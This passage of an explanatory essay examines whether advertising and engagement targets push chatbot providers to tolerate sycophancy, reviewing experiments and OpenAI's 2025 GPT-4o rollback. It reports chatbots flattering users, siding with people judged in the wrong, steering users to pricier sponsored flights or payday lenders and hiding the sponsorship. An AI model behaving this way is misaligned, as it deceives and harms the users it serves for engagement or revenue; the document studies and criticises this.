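The researchers describe their result as "holding constant the quality of content on the platform". Engagement drift could violate that assumption. Suppose that in the example above only the ad-funded version drifts, and that the drift harms every user equally without their noticing. The advantage of advertising disappears once the harm reaches $5.40 per person. Someone who gives up a salary because of a flattering answer could lose thousands of dollars. The simulation can therefore support ad funding only if advertising leaves the product roughly as good as a subscription would.

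The advantage is likely to be smaller for chatbots for other reasons too. On a social network, each person who leaves because of the price makes the service less useful for her friends, and the simulation includes this loss. A chatbot is about as useful when a user's friends don't have it. Its provider also pays for the computing behind every free answer. The surplus figures themselves depend on an awkward conversion. The researchers asked people how much money they would want for giving up Facebook for four weeks, and assumed they would pay a twentieth of that to keep it.

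### Hiding toxic posts

Three of the same economists had already tested what happens when a platform's content gets better. In *Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media*, Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues (2025) recruited 742 people, mostly through advertisements on Twitter, to install another browser extension. After two weeks of recording, the extension began hiding toxic text on Facebook, Twitter and YouTube from a randomly chosen group, without telling them. Text counted as toxic if it was rude, disrespectful or unreasonable enough to make somebody leave a discussion. A program estimated what share of readers would call each post or comment toxic, and the extension hid anything above 30 percent.

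Over six weeks, the extension hid 7 percent of posts, comments and replies, which reduced the average toxicity of what people saw by 73 percent. Time on Facebook fell by 1.3 minutes a day, or 9.2 percent. People saw 27 percent fewer advertisements on Facebook and 6 percent fewer on Twitter. The researchers estimated the lost revenue at about $440 across all users. At Facebook's 2022 price of $6.72 per thousand views, the loss of 2.3 advertisements a day comes to about 65 cents per person over the six weeks.

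This is the most direct evidence so far that an ad-funded company can lose money by removing harmful but engaging material, and it comes from independent researchers who registered their plans in advance. The loss depends on the material, since YouTube reported that watch time rose slightly after it demoted tabloid-style videos.

Higher advertising prices could make up for the lost views. With 27 percent fewer views, Facebook would have to charge about 37 percent more for each one. The researchers doubt that advertisers care enough about toxicity to pay that much. Many advertisers complained about Twitter after Elon Musk bought it in 2022, and the price of a thousand views there fell from $1.75 to $0.68 the following year. By 2024 it had risen to $2.23.

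People in the treated group also spent 1.8 more minutes a day on related websites where the extension hid nothing, an increase of 22 percent. Most of this time went to other social media, such as Reddit. A platform that hides toxic posts when its rivals do not may therefore lose attention to them, and some of its users will go on reading toxic posts elsewhere. A chatbot provider that made its answers more candid could have the same problem if users could easily switch to a more flattering rival.

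The researchers then ran a survey experiment with 4,120 people to test whether extra engagement meant people were enjoying themselves. Those who saw more toxic posts were 18 percent more likely to open the comments, though they earned nothing for it. When asked how much they would charge to read similar posts in a later task, they seemed to want more money for hateful posts than for neutral ones, but not for posts that merely contained swearing. In his dissertation, *Essays on Economics of Media*, Beknazar-Yuzbashev (2025) calls toxicity potentially "engagement-enhancing but welfare-reducing". The clicks are good evidence that toxicity increases engagement, but the evidence that it reduces welfare is weaker.

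Correcting flattery might hurt a chatbot provider's business more than hiding toxic posts hurt Facebook's. Some people who clicked on hateful posts apparently would have preferred not to see them, whereas flattered users like the answers they get, at least until the advice goes wrong.

The experiment does not show that a subscription network would have behaved better. A network with a flat fee would lose money from hiding toxic posts only if the drop in use led people to cancel, and six weeks of browser records cannot show whether it would. The 65 cents measures only the advertising part of the incentive.

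The drop in use also depends on how precisely a company can remove the fault. Kalra (2024) ran a much larger experiment on an Indian platform similar to TikTok, replacing the ranked feed with randomly chosen posts for some of its 5 million participants. Their exposure to posts attacking minorities fell by 27 percent and their use of the platform by 35 percent. The browser extension removed far more toxicity with a quarter of the drop in use, because it left the rest of the feed alone, while a random feed also discards everything the ranking did well. By the same logic, a chatbot provider that can only withdraw a whole update has more to lose than one that can train away the flattery and keep the other improvements.

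### Chatbots that have a sponsor

Research on advertising in chatbots has mostly asked whether a model will push a sponsor's product on somebody who would be better off without it. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, describe seven situations in which the interests of the user and the company conflict:

- The model must recommend one of two equally good products, and the sponsored one costs more.
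- The user has already chosen a product, and a sponsor sells an equivalent.
- The model describes a sponsored and an unsponsored product, and could exaggerate or lie to help the sponsor.
- The model recommends a sponsored product to someone who might hesitate if she knew about the sponsorship.
- The sponsored product has a flaw that the model could leave out.
- The user wants help with a task that the model can do itself, but a sponsor sells the same help.
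- The sponsor's service would probably harm the user.

Most of the tests were set in an imaginary travel agency. The model's standing instructions suggested, but did not require, that it favour airlines that paid the company a commission. A customer then asked for a flight, and the sponsored option cost nearly twice as much as the alternative. The researchers ran each combination of model, reasoning setting and customer type 100 times. They chose the sponsoring airlines at random so that a model's bias for or against a particular airline would not affect the result.

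Of 23 models, 18 recommended the expensive sponsored flight more than half the time. Rates varied widely between models and between tasks:

| Model | Recommended the expensive sponsored flight | Promoted a paid study service after solving the user's maths problem | Suggested a sponsored payday lender to someone in financial trouble |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 83% | 47% | At least 60% |
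| GPT-5.1 | 50% | 0% | About 71% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 37% | 31–39% | At least 60% |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 28% | 25% | 1% or less |

Gemini's study-service rate is given as a range because the paper reports two different figures. Every model solved the maths problem before promoting anything, so none of them withheld help to create a sale. The models also did not lie about prices or flight times. But when a customer asked for a particular flight and the model brought up a sponsored alternative, it left out the sponsorship about 65 percent of the time on average. Even Claude 4.5 Opus, which almost never suggested a payday lender, did so in nearly every such case.

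The models recommended the expensive ticket 64 percent of the time when the customer seemed well off and 49 percent of the time when the customer seemed poor. In a follow-up test, the researchers varied the customer's wealth and the size of the commission. Most models gave some weight to the ticket's effect on the customer's finances, but they responded less consistently to the size of the commission. This suggests that they were following a hint in their instructions and seldom weighing the company's profit, although some already recommended the sponsor so often that a larger commission could hardly have raised the rate.

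Instructions about whose interests to serve could also make most models favor the customer's interests more, but GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini usually recommended the sponsor more often when given such instructions. Even when told to consider only the customer, they sometimes recommended the sponsor more than 90 percent of the time. A provider would therefore need to test the instructions on the model it actually used before relying on them.

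These rates do not describe what ChatGPT's users see. OpenAI says it keeps advertisements separate from answers, while Wu and colleagues put the sponsors into the model's instructions. Providers have also released newer models since the study, including ChatGPT's GPT-5.6 Luna.

### Steering someone toward a product is not the same as flattering her

A model that favours a sponsor has a different fault from one that has drifted toward agreement. Suppose the candle seller asks which wax melter to buy. A chatbot that favours a sponsor recommends the sponsor's $90 melter, although a $50 one would do the same job. One that has drifted toward agreement tells her that the melter she already had in mind is an excellent choice, and perhaps that her shop is bound to succeed. If she had the $50 melter in mind, the sponsor might want the chatbot to agree with her less.

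Steering requires a sponsor and something that makes the model favour that sponsor, such as an instruction or training that rewards sales. Engagement drift requires neither, so it also affects conversations in which nobody has anything to sell, like the one about the candle seller's resignation letter.

A provider therefore needs separate tests for steering and drift. It can test for steering by asking the same question with and without a sponsor and comparing the recommendations. That test would miss drift, because an overly agreeable model would be just as agreeable in both versions. Claude 4.5 Opus's refusal to promote payday lenders is little evidence of how it would respond to a bad business plan. Similarly, OpenAI could keep its promise that advertisements do not influence ChatGPT's answers and still tolerate drift.

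The sponsor study is still useful evidence about ad-funded companies. It shows that many models will put a commercial aim ahead of the user's interest after only a mild suggestion, so users depend heavily on what the provider asks for and what it tests, though the study cannot show what a provider will decide.

### Whether advertisements cost a provider trust

Advertising may also give a provider a reason for restraint if users who see advertisements trust the chatbot less or tell it less about themselves. Qin and co-authors tested part of this in a 2026 experiment, which Ji and colleagues use to support their model of chatbot advertising. People trusted an AI less when it showed an advertising disclosure with a product they had explicitly asked for, because the AI seemed less neutral. A provider could therefore lose some trust even if advertisers did not influence its answers.

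The market-research firm Zappi asked 1,000 American users of AI assistants how they would react to advertisements. *Consumers open to AI ads, but trust and personalization risks remain* reports that 27 percent said they would become less willing to use any personalisation, while another 25 percent would leave the assistant's memory on but opt out of ad targeting. The provider would then have less information about what users need, and its advertisers would have less information about whom to reach. The Facebook experiment suggests that poorly matched advertisements can reduce use.

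If people really did switch memory off, advertising could even reduce one kind of drift. Without its notes on the candle seller, the software would have less information for adapting its answers to her. It would also have no record that her savings cover only two months' rent, so its answers might become both less flattering and less useful.

In Zappi's *AI assistant ads*, based on the same survey, 22 percent of respondents said they would pay for a version without advertisements and 18 percent said they would switch to a different assistant. By coincidence, the ad-funded provider in the invented comparison would lose its whole gain from drift if about 18 percent of users left immediately. But the survey respondents were predicting their own behaviour and objecting to advertisements rather than to drift.

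Other studies suggest that many people would accept advertisements in exchange for more features. *Optimizing Monetization Strategies for Generative AI Firms* (Rosendo-Rios and Shukla, 2026) reports four experiments in which 1,063 people chose between hypothetical chatbot plans. Free users preferred a plan with advertisements and full features to a limited free plan. Some paying users also moved down to the plan with advertisements, but fewer did when the researchers offered two such plans. Advertising could therefore replace subscription income as well as add to what a provider earns from free users.

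PSE Consulting surveyed 4,250 people in the United States, Britain, France and Germany about AI shopping assistants. ASD Online's *AI Shopping’s Two-Tier Future* reports that 43 percent would use a free assistant even if advertising influenced its recommendations, while 27 percent would pay for an impartial one. Half of those aged 55 and over said advertisements lowered their trust, compared with about a third of those under 35. A provider with mostly young users might therefore expect to lose less trust by showing advertisements.

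Even a large penalty for advertisements would do little to discourage drift, because flattering answers are not labelled. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) tested the effect of labelling them. People who saw a warning that the AI was sycophantic trusted it slightly less and said they were slightly less likely to return. The largest effect on their stated likelihood of returning was 0.15 standard deviations. This means that if one person who saw the warning and one who did not were picked at random, the first would be less willing to return about 54% of the time, compared with 50% if the warning had no effect. The warning also had little effect on how far people followed the AI's advice. A provider that disclosed its chatbot's flattery might therefore lose few users over it.

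A hidden commercial motive seems to do more damage once people learn about it. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), people took advice from an AI agent with an undisclosed incentive. Those whose interface pointed out the agent's manipulative tactics had much less faith in its good intentions than the others did. After the researchers revealed the incentive to everyone, trust in AI in general fell in both groups. If the public reacted to a real scandal in the same way, rival chatbots would lose trust too, and the company that had tolerated the fault would bear only part of the harm.

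## Experiments on whether agreeable chatbots bring users back

The comparison of revenue models assumed that drift raises monthly retention from 90 to 91 percent. If agreeable answers don't bring people back or keep them chatting, a provider can correct flattery for little more than the cost of staff time, regardless of who pays for the chatbot.

Two studies from spring 2026 seem to conflict. In one, people said they would be more likely to return to a chatbot that took their side. In the other, people liked an ordinary chatbot slightly less when researchers made it more flattering.

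### Being told you were right

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) first tested 11 models. They gave each model 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum had judged all of these writers to be in the wrong, but the models sided with them 51 percent of the time on average. The models also endorsed 47 percent of a set of statements about doubtful conduct, such as pasting a former supervisor's signature onto work. Overall, the models affirmed people's actions 49 percent more often than other people did.

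The 47 percent figure counts only replies that took a clear side, and a typical model did so on just 1,432 of the 6,560 statements. An earlier version of the paper with the same title (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports that other ways of counting gave the same pattern. The tests ran from March to August 2025 on models such as GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 3.7, so they provide little evidence about the chatbots of late 2026.

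The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans, having registered their hypotheses and analyses in advance. In two of them, participants imagined that they had written one of the Reddit posts and read a reply that either backed them or told them they were wrong. In the third, 800 people recalled a quarrel of their own and discussed it with a chatbot for eight rounds. Both versions of the chatbot ran on GPT-4o. One had instructions to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable", and the other to treat them as the opposite.

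After the live chat, people whose chatbot had backed them rated themselves 25 percent more in the right than the others did and were 10 percent less willing to apologise or make amends. They also rated its answers more highly and trusted it more. They scored 0.61 points (13 percent) higher on a seven-point scale of how likely they were to use it again for similar questions. The written scenarios produced somewhat larger gaps.

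Participants often called the flattering chatbot "objective" or "fair", which suggests that many would return because they thought it had good judgement, rather than because they knowingly enjoyed being flattered.

Cheng and colleagues conclude that developers have little reason to curb sycophancy, because it encourages people to adopt a chatbot and keep using it. They doubt market forces alone will fix the problem and suggest that regulators could require sycophancy tests before a model is released.

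The experiments are good evidence that people prefer a chatbot that has just taken their side, but they did not test whether people come back to it, because participants had no chance to return. Participants answered a question about their future behaviour a few minutes after the chat, and such answers are a weak guide to what people do a month later.

The experiments also compared approval with disapproval rather than with a neutral reply, because the researchers found that people often took neutral replies as approval. The 0.61 points therefore measure the difference between hearing that you were right and hearing that you were wrong. A provider that corrected the candle seller's autumn answer would go back to something like the cautious spring one, without telling her that her plan was unjustified. The experiments therefore probably overestimate how many users a sensible correction would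 drive away.

### A chatbot that agrees even more

Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, took a chatbot that was already agreeable and made it more so. In March 2026 they recruited 1,510 Americans and gave each ten decisions from a set of thirty, mostly drawn from economics. These included how much of $3 to send to a stranger, how to divide money between a savings account and a stock-market fund, and how much tax somebody owed.

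Participants first said which way they were leaning. They then made some decisions alone, and for others they talked to a chatbot for about three minutes. The ordinary version had instructions meant to make it resemble ChatGPT. The more sycophantic version had the same instructions plus one to help people feel confident about the way they were leaning. Half of the chats ran on GPT-4o and half on the newer GPT-5.2.

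Even with the ordinary version, an average of 62 percent of the considerations the chatbot raised supported what the user was already inclined to do. The extra instruction increased that share to 77 percent.

After each chat, participants rated it and said whether they wanted the same chatbot or a different one for a later conversation. One of these choices could take effect for a randomly chosen 1 percent of participants, which gave everyone a small reason to answer honestly.

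| | Effect of extra sycophancy | Effect of using GPT-5.2 instead of GPT-4o |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Usefulness (1 to 5) | −0.07 | +0.18 |
| Enjoyment (1 to 5) | −0.03 | +0.12 |
| Share who wanted the same chatbot again (65% on average) | −1.5 percentage points | +5.6 percentage points |

All the effects of extra sycophancy are tiny, and the last could plausibly be chance, but they are all the opposite of what we would expect if people wanted more flattery. The newer model raised people's willingness to use the chatbot again nearly four times as much as the extra flattery lowered it. For decisions like these, a provider that wants people to return would do better to improve the model than to make it more agreeable.

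The more sycophantic version of the chatbot left people more confident in their choices than the ordinary version did, but they rated it as less useful. It also seemed to reduce their errors by less.

The study also found that moderate flattery did less harm than most researchers expected. People who talked to the ordinary chatbot moved away from their first inclination, compared with people who decided alone. The gap between people who had leaned in opposite directions shrank by 0.22 standard deviations, probably because the chatbot raised points they had missed. Extra sycophancy removed most of this effect. Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed 249 researchers, and 82 percent had predicted that the ordinary chatbot would widen the gap.

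Only one of the thirty decisions, how much people would pay for two bags of coffee, showed even a borderline sign of that effect. Chance could easily produce one such result in thirty tests. Still, this decision is the closest to an advertiser's interests, and it bears on the earlier conjecture that flattery might make people more willing to buy. If the effect is real, it works against the advertiser, because people who were reluctant to buy the coffee would become more reluctant.

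The measure of demand also has weaknesses. Participants who asked for a different chatbot may have been curious about it rather than dissatisfied with the first. The researchers also paid a bonus to participants who stayed engaged and on topic, which may have led people to judge the chats more like work than they would at home.

### Why the results differ

Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) included a neutral chatbot in their experiment, which Cheng and colleagues did not. In *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, they asked 500 people to discuss a personal problem briefly with each of three unlabelled versions of GPT-4o, which agreed with them, stayed neutral or challenged them. When asked which version they would most like to go on talking to, 54.6 percent of participants chose the agreeable one, compared with the third expected by chance.

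Those who picked the agreeable version tended to say it understood them best, but they were no more likely than the others to say it gave the most useful advice.

| Study | Topic | Versions compared | How people expressed a preference | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cheng and colleagues, live chat | Their own past quarrel | Approving and disapproving | Rating of how likely they were to return | Approving version 13% higher |
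| Ibrahim and colleagues, choice experiment | A personal problem | Agreeable, neutral and challenging | Choice of which one to continue with | 54.6% chose the agreeable version |
| Conlon and Schwardmann | Mostly economic decisions | Ordinary and more sycophantic | Choice that could take effect | More sycophantic version 1.5 points lower |

Much of the disagreement could come from differences in how agreeable the chatbots initially were. In the live chat, the approving version endorsed people's actions about as often as leading commercial models do, and the other version was far harsher than any commercial model. Conlon and Schwardmann started at roughly the commercial level of agreement and increased it. People may like more agreement up to about the level companies already supply but gain nothing beyond it, which would make all three results correct. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that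 companies may have already adjusted their models to what users prefer.

If that explanation is right, a provider's incentive to tolerate drift depends on how flattering its chatbot is. A provider whose chatbot had become much more flattering than people like would gain users by correcting it, so it would have no financial reason to wait. But a provider that reduced the ordinary level of flattery to neutral might lose users. A company could therefore quickly withdraw an embarrassing update and still keep the milder flattery that brings people back.

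The topic probably matters too. Someone working out a tax bill wants the right number, while someone who has fallen out with her sister may want to hear that it wasn't her fault. In the economic study, people were keener to consult the chatbot about decisions that were complex or had a correct answer than about those that involved morals or guessing what others would do. Conlon and Schwardmann acknowledge that sycophancy may have stronger effects in matters closer to a person's identity or ego. The candle seller is asking whether two months' rent is enough, which is mostly arithmetic, but also whether she is the sort of person who could run a business.

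How people expressed their preferences explains less. Stated intentions are unreliable, but this is a weak reason to favour the economic study, because its choices had only a small chance of having consequences. The people who chose among the three versions of GPT-4o also had to give up two chatbots to keep one.

Users also differ in how they respond to flattery. For *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*, Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana (2026) collected 3,600 posts and about 140,000 comments from the second half of 2025 on the main Reddit forum for ChatGPT users. Some people were annoyed that every answer opened with praise. One user, who was building a start-up with ChatGPT's help, deliberately gave it bad ideas and found that it supported them all. Others were coping with trauma, illness or isolation and went to ChatGPT for affirmation. People who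 post about a chatbot's flattery are not typical users, so the study cannot show how common each group is.

The average effect can be small even when flattery has large, opposite effects on different users. Suppose, as an invented example, that extra flattery makes 10 users in 100 more likely to return and 12 less likely, by the same amount. A provider that made its chatbot more flattering for everyone would lose slightly more return visits than it gained. If its software instead learned from notes on earlier chats which users liked flattery, and flattered only them, the provider would get the gain without the loss. Experiments that give everyone in a group the same version, with no memory of earlier chats, cannot detect this kind of drift.

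### Sycophancy across companies and over time

Conlon and Schwardmann also checked whether models are becoming more sycophantic. They sent the opening messages from their experiment to 54 other models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, DeepSeek, Mistral, Alibaba and xAI, and counted the points each reply made for and against what the user was inclined to do. Every model favoured the user's side on average, but less than the more sycophantic version in the experiment did. The earliest models were somewhat less sycophantic than later ones. Since 2024, sycophancy has risen so slowly that the increase may be due to chance. At that pace, models would take about ten years to become as sycophantic as the more sycophantic version in the experiment.

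This is reassuring about the industry as a whole, but it only partly addresses engagement drift. The check scores each model once, at its release date, so it can't show how smaller updates change a chatbot between releases. It also covers only first replies, whereas flattery may build up over a long conversation. In about a quarter of cases, the researchers found no considerations on either side and entered a score of 50 percent, which makes the models look more balanced and more alike than the remaining replies alone would.

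The 54 models also answered through the access that companies sell to software developers. Most people use an app, where the company adds instructions of its own and often a memory. Klem and Peters (2026), in *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, compared the two. They sent the same Reddit quarrels to four chatbots through both routes and looked for four signs of sycophancy:

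- The reply validates the writer's feelings or behaviour.
- It softens criticism that the writer deserves.
- It accepts the writer's description of the situation without question.
- It tells both parties that they are in the right when each describes the same quarrel.

| Chatbot | Sycophantic replies in the app | Sycophantic replies through developer access | Difference in percentage points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
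| ChatGPT | 81.6% | 63.6% | +18.0 |
| Claude | 63.8% | 45.4% | +18.4 |
| Gemini | 57.4% | 47.1% | +10.3 |
| DeepSeek | 60.5% | 68.3% | −7.8 |

These totals combine four quite different behaviours, and softened criticism is sometimes just politeness. But three of the four apps were clearly more sycophantic than the versions researchers usually test, so the 54-model check may understate how sycophantic the public's chatbots are. It may also have missed a rise over time, if companies have made their apps' instructions more agreeable while the underlying models stayed the same. Klem and Peters cannot test that, because they measured each app over one short period. Conlon and Schwardmann did collect some replies from ChatGPT itself, and consider their ordinary chatbot a fair imitation of it.

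The differences between companies do not match how they make money. Anthropic sells no advertisements, yet the gap between its app and its developer version was as large as OpenAI's. Google earns most of its revenue from advertising, and its app had the lowest rate of the four. ChatGPT's app had the highest rate by a wide margin, which fits the concern about advertising, but its developer version, which carries no advertisements, was also well above Claude's and Gemini's. This comparison cannot settle the question because it covers only four products, which differ in much besides their funding.

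The trend also depends on the kind of sycophancy. Klem and Peters describe an earlier study in which Kirgis and colleagues held long simulated conversations with ChatGPT and scored its overt praise from 1 to 3 wherever it occurred. In the app, the average fell by about half, from 1.66 for GPT-4o to 0.78 for its successor, GPT-5. But a Reddit user quoted by Noshin and colleagues complained that ChatGPT 5 agreed with everything and had made her health anxiety worse. A provider can remove compliments, which are easy to notice, and still leave the agreement in place.

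### Weeks of use

Ibrahim and colleagues tested whether flattery loses its appeal over time in a three-week experiment with 1,364 Americans. They randomly assigned people to an agreeable, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to none. Those with a chatbot had twelve conversations about matters such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. The researchers chose topics where the user might be making a mistake, so that uncritical support could do harm.

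Compared with the neutral group, people with the agreeable chatbot felt more understood from the beginning, and that feeling grew faster, even though the software stored nothing between conversations. They also found the chats more helpful. People in every group still preferred to take personal problems to friends and family, but the agreeable chatbot weakened that preference by 0.37 points on a seven-point scale compared with the neutral one.

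They spent as much time with other people as the neutral group did but were slightly less satisfied with it (5.51 versus 5.70 out of 7). If a chatbot makes friends seem like harder work, people may turn to it more often later, but three weeks is too short to tell whether this happens.

The trial provides almost no evidence about retention, because the researchers scheduled the conversations and paid participants for them, with a $10 bonus for finishing all twelve. About 16 percent of those with a chatbot dropped out, and the rate did not differ significantly among the three versions. Most people will finish even a dull conversation if they are paid, though a very strong effect of flattery might still have shown up in the dropout rates.

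A separate one-off experiment in the same paper complicates the advertising argument. After chatting with the agreeable version, people felt more strongly that they had talked their problem through enough. Someone who has had enough reassurance may close the app sooner, even if she opens it again the next day. Agreeable answers could then raise the number of days on which people use a chatbot while lowering the number of messages they send each time. That combination would be profitable under flat-rate subscriptions. It would be worth less to a provider paid by advertisers than the earlier calculations suggested, because they assumed both more messages and longer stays.

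The best-known trial of ChatGPT measured its effects on users' wellbeing, not whether agreeableness brought them back. *Early methods for studying affective use and emotional wellbeing in ChatGPT* reports that nearly 1,000 people used the chatbot for four weeks, by text or voice. The researchers varied the voice's personality and measured loneliness, time with other people and emotional dependence. A more engaging voice did not leave people worse off than a neutral voice or text. People who used ChatGPT for longer each day fared worse, but they had chosen how long to use it, so the chatbot may not have been the cause. OpenAI and MIT Media Lab carried out the research and published the results before peer review.

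The trial did not vary how readily ChatGPT agreed with people, so it cannot show whether agreement increases use. A more helpful companion study of nearly 40 million ChatGPT conversations found few signs of emotional engagement in most of them. Even among heavy users of the voice feature, only a small group engaged emotionally with ChatGPT much of the time. OpenAI and MIT Media Lab warn that effects on such a small group may not show up in platform-wide averages.

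Changes among a few heavy users may affect one average but barely move another. Suppose 98 users in 100 send 200 messages a month and the other two send 1,000. An update makes the chatbot more flattering. The 98 use it as before, but the other two become attached to it and double their use. The number of daily users stays about the same, while total messages rise by 9 percent. A product team could read that as a modest improvement for everybody.

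At the message costs used earlier, a subscription provider would go from breaking even on each of these two people to losing $20 a month. An ad-funded provider would go from earning $20 a month on each to earning $40. Attachment among a few heavy users therefore creates a larger difference between the two business models than a small change in everyone's behaviour does. The ad-funded provider would gain less if these conversations often turned to the sensitive subjects on which OpenAI doesn't allow ads.

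The clearest published test of actual retention comes from a different kind of product, Chai Research's app, which offers chatbots as companions and fictional characters. In 2023 the company reported A/B tests on groups of 10,000 new users. It trained a second model to predict which replies would keep people talking, and used it to choose among several candidate replies. Conversations became up to 70 percent longer, and retention rose by more than 30 percent.

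These tests show that a provider can train a chatbot to bring people back, and the effect can be large, but they don't show that agreement was the reason, since funny, dramatic or romantic replies can also keep someone talking. The underlying model was also weak by later standards, so there was plenty of room to make the conversations more interesting. People open a companion app for the conversation itself, whereas many open ChatGPT to finish a task.

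### The trial nobody has published

None of these studies varies only the agreeableness of a general assistant such as ChatGPT or Claude, lets people use it as they please for months, and counts how many remain. Academic researchers would struggle to run such a trial. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise in monthly retention from 90 to 91 percent, they would need about 13,500 people in each group. The three-week trial had about 340. An academic experiment could easily miss a one-point rise, which was enough to make flattery profitable in the earlier comparison.

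Large providers have enough users to run A/B tests of this kind and do so routinely, as OpenAI did before it released its agreeable updates in 2025, but they rarely publish the results. Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, which argues a case without reporting an experiment, point out that even the platforms seldom learn whether a conversation helped with the user's underlying problem. They argue that retention targets and usage-based pricing reward continued conversation even when less would be better. Both incentives also exist at companies without advertisers.

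Anderson and colleagues propose that providers offer an optional mode designed for people's long-term well-being, in which the chatbot may disagree with them. In the choice experiment with three versions of GPT-4o, about 45 percent of people picked the neutral or the challenging version, which suggests sizeable demand for such a mode. But the people who most need a candid answer might be the least likely to switch it on.

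The studies also don't compare people who see advertisements with people who pay. The earlier calculations assumed that drift has the same effect on both groups, but paying users may rely on a chatbot more for work, where errors become apparent, and care less for praise. If drift raised retention only among ad-funded users, it would increase the lifetime margin on each of them by 22 percent, as before, and reduce the margin on each subscriber by 2.5 percent, as it did on a business seat. If only subscribers stayed longer, the margin would rise by 8 percent on each subscriber and by 10 percent on each ad-funded user, whose extra messages would still earn money.

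To test whether advertising strengthens the incentive to tolerate engagement drift, a provider would have to show advertisements to a random half of its free users and give a random half of each group a less agreeable version of the chatbot. If the less agreeable version reduced income more among users who saw advertisements, the difference would measure how much advertising adds to the cost of correcting drift. Comparing free and paying users of the same chatbot would not be enough, because people who choose to pay differ from those who don't.

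## OpenAI's decisions about agreeable versions of ChatGPT in 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI gave small groups of ChatGPT users different versions of an update and compared how they used them. This came close to a trial of how agreeableness affects use, but the versions also differed in other ways. One version brought people back more often. OpenAI released it to everyone and withdrew it within days. ChatGPT did not carry advertisements until February 2026.

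OpenAI has published explanations of that episode and of the models that followed. Most of what outsiders know about the arguments inside the company comes from two newspaper investigations. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), in The New York Times, draws on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees, some of whom spoke with OpenAI's approval and some anonymously. *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google* (Schechner, Jin and Hagey, 2025), in The Wall Street Journal, relies on an internal memo and on unnamed people who had worked on the models. *As Google Gains In AI, OpenAI Is Racing To Fend It Off* (Low, 2025) reprints the Journal article at length. OpenAI has an interest in presenting a bad release as an honest mistake, and readers cannot check what the unnamed employees saw.

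### Training on what users liked

The April update changed GPT-4o, which had been ChatGPT's default model since May 2024. According to Schechner and colleagues, ChatGPT showed users pairs of answers millions of times a day, and OpenAI trained GPT-4o on which ones they preferred. Early versions trained heavily on these choices barely improved on the company's tests of science and reasoning, but did far better than expected on LM Arena, a public website where visitors compare two models' answers and pick the one they like.

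One person who worked on the model said the method also raised the number of daily users, and called the increase a "wow" bump. This is a rare report about actual use, which most of the experiments on flattery did not measure. But it comes from one unnamed person and includes no figure, and a count of daily users cannot isolate the effect of the training method from everything else that changed. Some employees warned that relying too much on these preferences could make the model unsafe, but engineers kept using them in later updates.

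Nick Turley told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that when OpenAI began tracking use closely in early 2023, some colleagues asked why it mattered whether anybody used the product. By April 2025, the share of people who returned each day or week had become an important measure of an update's success.

Signs of trouble appeared before the April release. In March, Altman and other executives received puzzling emails from people who said ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had. Altman asked colleagues to look into it. At the time, OpenAI's investigators were searching conversations for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, but not yet for psychological distress, so the company could not tell how common such conversations were.

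### The April update

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company trains an update. The company first shows the model examples of ideal answers. It then scores the model's own answers using several reward signals and trains the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. The signals measure things such as whether an answer is correct, is safe and appeals to users, and each has a weight in the total score.

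The April update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI believes this and other changes, including improvements to memory, weakened the main signal that had been limiting sycophancy.

An invented example shows how that can happen. Suppose the cautious answer to the candle seller scores 70 on the main signal and 45 on users' clicks, while the encouraging answer scores 65 and 60. If clicks count for a tenth of the total, the cautious answer wins by 67.5 to 64.5. If they count for three tenths, the encouraging answer wins by 63.5 to 62.5, even though its score on the main signal is still lower.

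OpenAI says each change looked beneficial when it tested the changes separately. The company then had to decide whether to release the combined version, which employees called HH. Its account of that decision differs from what employees told reporters.

| | OpenAI's account | Employees' account, from Hill and Valentino-DeVries |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A/B test | The users who tried the update seemed to like it | Users preferred its answers and were more likely to return daily |
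| Staff concerns before release | Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but hands-on testing did not explicitly flag sycophancy | The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found the model too eager to validate users and keep them talking, and opened a channel to discuss sycophancy |
| Reason for release | Positive signals from users | Performance measures outweighed the team's judgement |
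| Version restored afterwards | An earlier one with more balanced answers | The version from late March, which was also sycophantic |

The disagreement over staff concerns matters because a provider can only tolerate drift it knows about. If a team had already identified the problem, OpenAI released a model with a fault it had heard about. Both accounts could be partly true, since people may discuss a problem in a chat channel without raising it in a formal review.

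Even by OpenAI's own account, it could readily have found the fault. Its staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, and avoiding it was part of the Model Spec, OpenAI's published guide to how its models should behave. But none of the tests an update had to go through before release measured sycophancy. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI was working on such a test and that Anthropic had developed one in 2022.

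### The rollback

OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April, and users complained almost at once about unearned praise. One jokingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it had potential. Late on Sunday, OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery, and on Monday it began restoring an earlier version, which took about a day. On Tuesday afternoon, Altman posted that the rollback was complete for free users and that paying users would follow, according to Fortune.

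OpenAI published its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that day. It blamed the sycophancy on too much attention to short-term feedback, and promised to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. In its second explanation, on 2 May, OpenAI went further and said that releasing the update had been "the wrong call". It promised to test for sycophancy before future releases, and to block a release over the model's behaviour even when A/B tests looked good.

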